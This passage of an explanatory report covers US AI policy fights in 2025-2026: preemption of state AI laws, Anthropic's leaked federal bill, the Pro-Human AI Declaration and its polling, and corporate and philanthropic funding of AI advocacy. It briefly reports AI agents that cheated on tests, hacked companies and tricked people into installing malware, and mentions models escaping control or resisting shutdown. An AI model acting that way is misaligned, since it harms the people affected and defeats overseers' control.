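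The Senate agreed in the early hours of July 1. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removal. Outside groups had persuaded far fewer senators than the vote suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats opposed the ban, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and others had come out against the ban, the remaining Republicans had little reason to defend a measure that was going to fail.

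Blackburn's explanation is the best evidence of what moved a senator, and it suggests that child-safety advocates, the music industry and conservative activists influenced her. The evidence for the unions' influence is weaker, because most of the senators closest to them were Democrats who already opposed the ban. The American Federation of Musicians and SAG-AFTRA had signed the unions' letter and may have contributed to Blackburn's concern about "creators", but musicians and record labels had been raising that concern in Tennessee for more than a year. The Republican governors probably mattered too, because senators of their own party could not dismiss them as hostile to Trump. None of this proves that any one letter changed a vote.

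In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht gives most of the credit to popular opposition that reached the Senate through Bannon and Blackburn. He argues that the opposition worked because senators thought it was genuine, and that PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. This is opinion, not reporting, but it fits Blackburn's own explanation and the order of events.

These groups were mostly not defending frontier AI laws, but their victory protected SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Under a federal ban, California and New York could still have passed the bills, but enforcing them would probably have risked a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. Of the four contests, this one gives the strongest evidence that non-specialist organisations changed the outcome for catastrophic-risk policy. They did so by defending the states' power to act, which didn't require them to agree on how the states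 should use it.

### Preemption after the Senate vote

Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025 but gave up in early December. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. NetChoice, a technology trade association, welcomed the order, while the president of the American Federation of Teachers condemned it.

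In a March 2026 framework for legislation, the White House asked Congress for a single national policy that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Such a policy would directly threaten laws like SB 53. Unions and their allies asked Congress in their April letter to leave states free to go further.

Supporters of preemption have repeatedly made exceptions for child-safety laws. Cruz's deal with Blackburn exempted them, Trump's order directed officials not to propose overriding them, and the March framework left states some power to protect children. None of the three offered similar protection to laws on catastrophic risk or automated management. These exceptions are strong evidence of child-safety advocates' influence, because supporters of preemption kept conceding the same point before negotiations had finished. They also show a danger for the wider coalition, since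 a preemption bill that fully satisfied the child-safety groups might lose some of its most effective critics and still override every state law on frontier AI.

In June, federal legislators Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released draft safety rules called the Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. With all three opposed, it is difficult to tell whose objections mattered most. Unions and technology companies are unlikely to want the same amendments, so a change that satisfies one side could easily increase the other's opposition.

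Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act that same month. Its co-sponsors come from both parties, which shows that audits and incident reports can attract bipartisan support in Congress, but it doesn't show which outside groups helped recruit them. The clearest link between the state contests and the next Congress is Wiener, who won a House seat in November. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines for violations and whistleblower protections. Several of these ideas come from SB 1047, and opponents had cut some of them from SB 53.

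### The state sponsors' statement and Anthropic's leaked bill

By September 2026 the legislators behind the state laws thought government was moving too slowly. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let outsiders verify it. The five signatories included Wiener and two legislators from Illinois, which had by then enacted its own frontier AI law. The signatories cited AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

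The sponsors were asking for more than they had been able to legislate. SB 53, for example, gives the state no power to slow development. They said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that their request did not replace state, federal or international action. Nine days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. The sponsors may have encouraged him, but employees of frontier companies had already asked in July for the tools to pace AI research, and he had his own reasons to be alarmed by that summer's incidents.

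Anthropic had also been privately circulating a federal bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could stop the model. Independent evaluators would assess the danger, though AI companies might pay their salaries.

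California's SB 53 uses almost the same numbers, but to define the disasters that developers must plan for. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that a disaster of that size was imminent before it could act. The FRONTIER Act would also require an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order without going to a judge first. A court hearing could take too long if a model could copy itself or attack other systems within hours.

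Anthropic defended its draft AI safety bill as a set of sensible policies it had promoted since June. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They also objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

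That promise is unusually direct evidence that critics can change a clause, but it came from a company revising its own draft, and the draft's best-documented critics were safety advocates rather than unions or churches. The leak also gave them a rare chance to respond to a private proposal. Depending on the new wording, Anthropic could still end up asking Congress to replace SB 53, which it endorsed in 2025.

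## How did unions, churches and safety researchers agree on one declaration?

The groups that helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 didn't have to agree on what the states should do. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 4, 2026 required more agreement because it contains 33 principles for AI, including a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories include unions, evangelical leaders, bereaved parents and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute, the specialist safety group behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, organised the declaration.

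### The meeting in New Orleans

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that the institute first tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan. Participants wrote the text over several workshops, according to the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). About 90 people then met in a New Orleans hotel from January 26 to 28 to ratify it. They didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

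The event's web page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists about 100 people. They include staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, as well as a rabbi and Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's suicide. The list also includes the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI's American branch. A dozen people worked for the Future of Life Institute, and only one, from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, worked for a union body. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, couldn't attend but helped draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that she had spent a lot of time over the previous few months talking to Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

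The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. It had included industry in its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the 23 principles that came out of it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on futures, said the exclusion was deliberate because corporate interests tended to dominate such meetings through their size and money. Excluding companies probably also made agreement easier, since nobody present would have to comply with the rules. But it meant no frontier developer was there to explain which of the proposed controls it knew how to build.

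Marianna Richardson works for the G20 Interfaith Forum, whose association signed the declaration. Her *Keep the Future Human* describes an opening speech by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive. He argued that companies were in a "race to replace" people, and that superintelligence would absorb power rather than give it to its makers. Participants then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and freedom and privacy, which match three of the declaration's five headings. In her account, the risk of systems escaping control comes up mainly in Aguirre's speech, which suggests that the specialists supplied that part of the declaration and their partners shaped much of the rest.

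Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of attendees. That figure may be a poor measure of how hard the bargaining was, because proposals that divided attendees might never have reached a vote. Attending didn't commit anyone to signing. Neither the ACLU nor the Heritage Foundation is on the declaration's list of organisations.

### Whose concerns are in the 33 principles?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, which the table groups by the concerns they address. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34, perhaps because the event page lists one principle twice.

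| Heading | Core safety argument | Both | Partners' own concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No superintelligence race; off-switch; no reckless architectures; independent oversight | Two principles on human control; honesty about capabilities | None |
| Avoiding concentration of power | None | No corporate welfare; democratic authority over major changes; no permanent limits on society's options | No monopolies; shared prosperity; genuine value |
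| Protecting the human experience | None | None | Family and community; child protection; healthy development; mental health tests for chatbots; labels on AI content; no deceptive identity; no addiction |
| Human agency and liberty | None | No legal personhood for AI; trustworthiness | Liberty; data rights; psychological privacy; no enfeeblement |
| Responsibility of AI companies | None | Developer liability; criminal penalties for executives; safety standards; no regulatory capture; explanations of failures | No use of AI to escape liability; professional duties for AI in fields such as medicine |
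| **Total** | **4** | **13** | **16** |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, someone who fears that a company could use AI to seize power might count the principle on monopolies as part of the safety case.

The four principles in the first column are also among the most demanding. "No reckless architectures" would rule out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. "Independent oversight" would require a review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. The reviewers could forbid the project, a power that California's SB 53 does not give the state.

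The 13 shared principles let partners support the same rule for different reasons. Holding developers liable could get a bereaved family compensation and also make a company more careful with a dangerous model. Churches may oppose legal personhood for AI because they believe people have a unique dignity, while safety researchers may worry that a system with legal rights would be harder to switch off.

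The declaration adopts much of the policy that the core safety argument calls for, but very little of the argument's forecast. It never mentions human extinction. The preamble warns about jobs, democracy, childhood and faith, and "catastrophic harm" appears only in the principle on criminal penalties. A union could therefore support the ban on superintelligence just to protect its members' jobs. Tegmark encouraged this reasoning when he told AFP that superintelligence could, by definition, replace every human job.

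### Wording that different groups could sign

Most of the principles are one sentence long and don't define their terms. The "Shared prosperity" principle calls for AI's benefits to reach people broadly but doesn't mention taxes, so a socialist and a free-market conservative can both accept it.

The prohibition on superintelligence would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably, along with strong public support. People can therefore sign whether they expect those conditions to be met within a few years or never. Although the institute had kept companies out of the drafting, the signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who in 2025 announced a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

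The declaration also leaves out most of the means of achieving its goals. It doesn't mention a treaty, a licensing agency, China or preemption. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme who attended the meeting, told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the final text restricts AI control only of weapons of mass destruction.

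In the Future of Life Institute's version from New Orleans, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The institute put its own name on the preamble, so a signatory who disliked the phrase "race to replace" could treat it as the organisers' opinion.

Some organisations also stated reservations. The Project Liberty Institute strongly supported the declaration's vision but wrote that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". In a longer statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the declaration's spirit and affirmed its five headings, but not each of the 33 principles. It added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None of these demands concerns superintelligence, so the institute's signature is weak evidence that organised labour wants a ban. The AFL-CIO itself did not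 sign. The Verge corrected Nguyen's article after the Future of Life Institute wrongly named the federation as a signatory.

### One demand or 33?

Five months earlier, the same organisers had taken a very different approach with their Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which makes a single demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence under almost the same conditions. Its signatories include Prince Harry, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti and five Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

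A signature on the Statement, which contains only the prohibition, is easier to interpret than one on the declaration, which could mean support for that prohibition or for labels on chatbots. But the declaration gives organisations that mainly work on other issues a reason to join, and they have staff, members and lobbyists. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could put only so much pressure on legislators by itself, but legislators would be nervous if it joined with other unions, religious groups and some political opponents.

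A change in wording slightly weakened the demand. The Statement requires a consensus that development "will be done" safely, while the declaration requires only that it "can be done" safely. A scientist might think safe development is possible but doubt that competing companies would take enough care. That scientist could accept that the declaration's condition had been met, but not the Statement's.

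By early December 2026, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had backed the declaration. The number of organisations is a poor measure of its support, because the list includes the French Center for AI Safety twice, several very small businesses and an entry listed as "Self". A few large organisations, such as the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen, probably matter more than most of the others combined.

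### What did the declaration's poll measure?

The Future of Life Institute also worked with the firm Tavern Research to poll 1,004 likely American voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3 points. The difference probably comes from weighting, which makes some people's answers count more than others'.

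The pollsters asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, one statement described AI that serves people, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protections for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The other described fast progress, few heavy rules, safety mainly through engineering and real-world testing, and market competition determining what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, with support from 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters.

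A pair like this makes people accept or reject a whole package. Someone who wanted strict protection for children but light rules for medical AI had no way to say so. The first statement also listed popular goals without mentioning downsides, such as delayed treatments or a greater risk of falling behind China. Fewer people might have chosen it over a more attractive alternative. The result is good evidence that voters prefer human control to a lightly regulated race, but it doesn't show how much they would give up for that control.

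The pollsters also asked about individual principles. 69% of people agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and 9% disagreed, while 83% agreed with requiring an off-switch for powerful systems. These questions are closer to the core safety argument than the pairs are, but they have a different weakness. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, especially on subjects they have rarely thought about. Asking people to choose between two statements reduces that problem, which is a good reason to use pairs if both statements are fairly written.

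The poll published with the October Statement gave people more options. Transformer reported that 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% wanted it developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The declaration's poll could not separate these two groups, because a person who wants a permanent ban can also agree with a temporary one.

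### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute launched an advertising campaign in February, shortly before it published the declaration. On September 15 it held the Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown.

The line-up was even broader than the list of people invited to New Orleans. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, it included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic; the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt; Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco; and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Weingarten and Garcia were also due to speak, as was Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws.

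Bernie Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Both men want tougher limits on AI companies, but it would be hard to negotiate Sanders's treaty while carrying out Bannon's plan. The declaration had avoided this dispute by not mentioning China. Curi observed in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that speakers mostly agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be.

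They also came for different reasons. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence and admitted he had sometimes held back for fear of sounding alarmist. Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers." Before the event, Weingarten pointed to her union's student-data agreement with Microsoft as the kind of solution emerging while Congress did nothing. Garcia said parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Her position matters to the whole coalition because supporters of preemption have repeatedly offered exceptions for child-safety laws.

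Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). She may have been responding to the companies' warnings rather than to the assembly.

### Have the signatories acted on the safety principles?

The 33 principles describe what companies and governments should do. They don't commit signatories to any action, so an organisation can sign without changing its own work.

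Wilkins reports in *Injury to One* that in April union leaders joined Sanders in renewing his call for a pause on AI development, but wanted the pause to last until workers had adequate safety nets. This policy matched the core safety argument, though their stated reason was different. The AFT's July resolution includes principles similar to many in the declaration but omits the prohibition on superintelligence and the off-switch, both of which the union had endorsed four months earlier.

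In June, more than 130 groups wrote to congressional leaders opposing the Great American AI Act because it would freeze state AI laws for three years. Demand Progress organised the letter, and Common Cause and Public Citizen signed it. All three, or their affiliates, had endorsed the declaration. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress's education fund had told the New Orleans participants that everyone worried about AI was on the same side. But when he argued against the bill, he cited sexual deepfakes, automated decisions about people's health and jobs, and chatbots that pushed minors towards suicide (Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). If the campaign succeeds, it will also protect state laws on frontier AI, so signatories can help the safety cause without using its arguments.

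At least one signatory, Humans First, gave up on working across party lines. It held a meeting of conservatives and progressives in a New York church hall in March, but a month later it announced that it would become a group of "grassroots conservatives" supporting an "America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. It could still campaign for the declaration's principles, but it would be less useful for persuading Democrats.

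The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled eight days after the assembly, would go further than the declaration by making the ban permanent. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it would also cover AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. An organisation could therefore support the declaration and reasonably oppose the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes support from experts and employees of AI companies, not unions or churches, though it does not give a full list of supporters.

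Weingarten went further than most of the other non-specialist signatories when she called for a pause in December. But her call came nine months after the declaration and followed a summer of alarming incidents, so her signature may have had little to do with it.

Some groups have adopted the core safety argument without signing the declaration. One is Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. Its petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which supports the Sanders-Casar bill, opens with top scientists' warnings that AI has a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

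## Whose money is behind the support, and does it matter?

The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, helped run the poll that showed the declaration's principles were popular, and advertised for the same cause. An opponent of AI rules can fairly ask how much of the support would exist without the institute's money. The usual accusation is astroturfing, or presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public support. AI companies face the same accusation, and the best-documented case involves OpenAI.

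### Does a sponsor make support less real?

A senator who gets 5,000 calls about AI cares less about the callers' votes than about what the calls indicate about everyone else's views. If people called without prompting, many more probably agree with them. If an advocacy group recruited the callers and gave them a script, the calls mostly show that the group had money and a good contact list.

Leicht uses this reasoning to argue against building a popular movement for AI safety. He warns that once opponents discover a sponsor, they can dismiss even people who would have objected anyway. He doubts that senators would have given public opposition to the 2025 ban on state AI laws the same weight if safety groups had first spent months organising on the populist right. He also wrote that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking AI safety funding and dismissing advice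 they could link to the major donors.

Some supporters of a movement reply that votes count no matter who motivated them. Leicht thinks this overlooks how politicians read public opinion. A stronger reply is that nearly all political organising has a sponsor. Unions pay organisers out of members' dues, and few bereaved parents could afford repeated trips to Washington without financial help. Politicians can also use independent polls and election results to check whether a campaign reflects wider opinion. A sponsor makes a crowd weaker evidence of what the public thinks, though the people in it may be sincere.

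Hiding the sponsor is worse, because legislators then can't judge how much to discount the support. Leicht would prefer groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists. These groups are more credible than a general safety movement, but that also makes them attractive to a company looking for allies.

### The child-safety coalition that OpenAI paid for

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children's use of chatbots that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, the two organisations proposed rival ballot measures. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

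OpenAI's role was therefore public from the start. It also appears in *Statement of Members* (2026), a form OpenAI filed with California on January 22. The form lists the campaign committee as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI".

Other child-safety groups objected to the measure, and its backers put it on hold to negotiate with legislators. In March the coalition emailed child-safety groups across the country, asking them to endorse a list of policy priorities. The San Francisco Standard found that neither the emails nor the coalition's website mentioned OpenAI, which was paying for all of it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. At least two groups withdrew when they found out. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling", according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That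 OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's involvement beforehand and declined to join.

The coalition's emails fit the definition of astroturfing, even though anyone who searched the state's records could have found the sponsor. The groups that left had been willing to endorse the vague and fairly uncontroversial priorities until they learned who was asking.

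The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a letter in March asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure completely. EPIC said the measure would limit families' ability to sue, and at least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. The letter said that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules."

The legislature later passed SB 1119, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess risks to children and, in some cases, to warn parents when a child threatens self-harm. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in August to support the bill, praising its age checks and independent audits. Newsom signed it on September 10. Maria Raine, who is suing OpenAI over the death of her son Adam, said the law would save lives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots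 safer* (2026).

OpenAI's money did not make the policy bad, because a company and a grieving mother can want the same law. The coalition might have kept more allies if it had named its sponsor in the first email, though some would have stayed away regardless. When OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in May, Golin welcomed the momentum for a bill he supported, but Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026) told legislators to listen to parents and advocates rather than technology companies.

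### What did company money do to the teachers' union?

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) named its corporate funders when it launched its AI academy in July 2025. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI promised $10 million, partly in technical help, and Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year.

That month the union's president, Randi Weingarten, said individual teachers lacked the power to protect pupils' privacy and needed "digital agreements with the companies on privacy, safety, ethics". She was speaking to Sparks (2025) in *AFT’s Randi Weingarten on Kids’ Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives*. The union signed such an agreement with Microsoft 14 months later.

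The companies' money did not keep the union quiet. Within a year Weingarten was asking for a tax on AI profits, and in December 2026 she called for a pause on dangerous frontier systems, which would hurt OpenAI far more than losing a few school contracts.

The money may still have had an effect. Teachers who train on Microsoft's and OpenAI's products are more likely to use them, and the companies may have wanted that more than political support. Weingarten might also have criticised the companies sooner without their funding. But the AFT gets most of its income from members' dues, so it could afford to lose the companies' money, while a coalition with a single funder could not afford to lose that funder.

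### Who pays for AI safety advocacy?

Specialist safety groups depend mainly on philanthropy. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Two of the most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump argue that safety groups want rules that favour Anthropic. Tallinn was funding research on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so his investment can't explain why he started, but it does give him a financial interest in how AI is regulated now.

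Some of this philanthropic money now funds efforts to reach the public. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin announced that it ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were due to elect a senator that November. The institute has also funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

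ControlAI pays established video creators. When the Inquirer article appeared, the 2025 and 2026 videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had together drawn just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration had drawn 1.6 million. An episode of *SciShow*, a popular science series made by Hank Green, drew 1.8 million views with ControlAI's sponsorship. The Frame Fellowship also supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their content dealt with AI's effects on society.

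The creators don't always share their sponsors' fears. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has run unsponsored interviews with people on several sides on his personal channel. Sponsorship gave ControlAI an audience, but view counts don't show how many people it persuaded.

A paid video isn't astroturfing if viewers can see who paid for it. But it is poor evidence of public concern, because safety groups buy videos partly to create concern they think is missing. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their worries about AI. Parents' fears about chatbots depended much less on donors.

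Leicht's warning has partly come true. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI. She told the Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised the field and undermined policy just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

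### Election money in 2026

Super PACs are American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from both opponents and supporters of stricter rules. The Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) noted that committees were still reporting on the campaign's final weeks on December 3, so earlier totals are incomplete.

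Leading the Future, the network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a single set of federal rules and opposes many state rules. Its main committee had raised $75.8 million by June 30, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). The couple had promised the network $50 million. By October, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the remaining $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

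The rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of the money goes on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries. TechCrunch later put Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which suggests that Public First spent nearly as much.

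Anthropic also set up a smaller committee, AnthroPAC, which its employees fund with contributions of up to $5,000 each. Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to candidates, up to a federal limit of $5,000 per candidate per election. Seven OpenAI employees opposed their company's president by giving more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter rules.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost narrowly in June after Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Groups that favoured AI safeguards had spent more than $19 million supporting him, more than twice as much, yet many people treated the result as a victory for industry money. Bores said the spending had helped to raise AI as an issue.

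By Sledge's count, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become, but Leading the Future said its money does more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

The network backed dozens of winners, most of them in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The largest loss was in South Carolina, where two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

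That claim is too strong, because several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. The Democrats it backed did better, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. Elon Musk gave at least $100,000 to each of 40 candidates, and only two won. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats that year, so the simplest explanation for most of these defeats is the candidates' party.

The advertising makes the results even harder to interpret. Researchers at the investigative group Bellingcat examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Koltai (2026) reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that an AI super PAC praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another advertisement called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Votes won with either slogan don't show what voters think of AI.

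Some people also complain that election spending cost safety advocates allies on the left. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that safety advocates and progressives had backed opposing candidates in North Carolina and California primaries. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development", and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez urged Democrats to refuse the industry's donations. A reader commenting under the article made the complaint about money most explicitly, calling spending linked to OpenAI and Anthropic "absolutely corrosive" and predicting lasting distrust of Anthropic for helping to defeat Nida Allam, a progressive in North Carolina.

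This is weak evidence of a lasting split. Shakir objected to the groups' attitude towards AI companies, not to election spending, and Sanders still shared a platform with the Future of Life Institute in September. But a safety group that accepts Anthropic's help in a primary will find it harder to convince progressives that it is independent of the industry.

### What do disclosure rules leave hidden?

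Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits can often keep their donors secret. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its funders. Public First Action is also a nonprofit, and the public knows about Anthropic's gifts to it because Anthropic announced them. Public First Action is barred from using those gifts for elections, but spending them on other work can free up another donor's money for campaigning.

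Even when a committee does report, its money can be hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group claims this broke the disclosure rules.

Campaigns that don't mention candidates face fewer disclosure requirements. US federal lobbying law doesn't cover appeals asking the public to contact legislators, so a group can run a large advertising campaign without reporting it as lobbying. American charities publish tax returns that list many of their grants, but usually months later and without donors' names. Under California's rules, OpenAI's name appeared in the title of its committee but not in the emails the committee sent to other groups. The European Union is stricter about advertising, and since October 2025 has required political advertisements,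 including those meant to influence legislation, to say who paid for them.

### How to check a coalition

Readers can learn a lot about a coalition by asking when it began, who pays for it, whether its members knowingly chose to join, and whether it has ever opposed its funder's interests.

| Coalition or project | When it began | Who pays | Members' decision | Positions against the funder's interest |
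|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | By January 2026, during OpenAI's ballot campaign | OpenAI | Some groups endorsed it without knowing about OpenAI | None known |
| AFT's AI academy | July 2025 | The union, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | The union's executive council endorsed it two weeks after the launch | The union's president later called for a pause on dangerous frontier systems |
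| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | The Future of Life Institute organised it | Organisations signed knowing who the organiser was, though the institute listed the AFL-CIO by mistake | Some signatories stated reservations |
| Alliance for a Better Future | March 2026 | Its launch announcement named no funders | People from nine organisations sit on its policy council | Impossible to judge without knowing the funders |

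The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative coalition that planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on protecting children from AI, according to Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026). Its members include well-established groups such as the Heritage Foundation, which is reassuring. But an employee can sit on a council without the employer having voted to join, so an announcement on each member's own website would help confirm its membership.

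A recent founding date proves little by itself, since some groups form in response to new harms, as when parents organize after chatbot deaths. It is more suspicious when a group appears just as a company needs support for a particular bill. The best places to look for a group's funding sources are state campaign records, tax returns and the funders' own announcements. If a coalition won't name its main donors when asked, readers have good reason to discount its claims of public support.

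Opposing a funder is the hardest of these signs of independence to fake, but only if the position would hurt the funder's interests. A group paid by Anthropic shows very little independence by supporting testing rules that Anthropic already follows. Weingarten's call for a pause is much better evidence of independence from OpenAI and Microsoft. It is weaker evidence of independence from Anthropic, because Amodei had already asked for a slowdown himself.

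## Which messages widen public support for AI safety rules?
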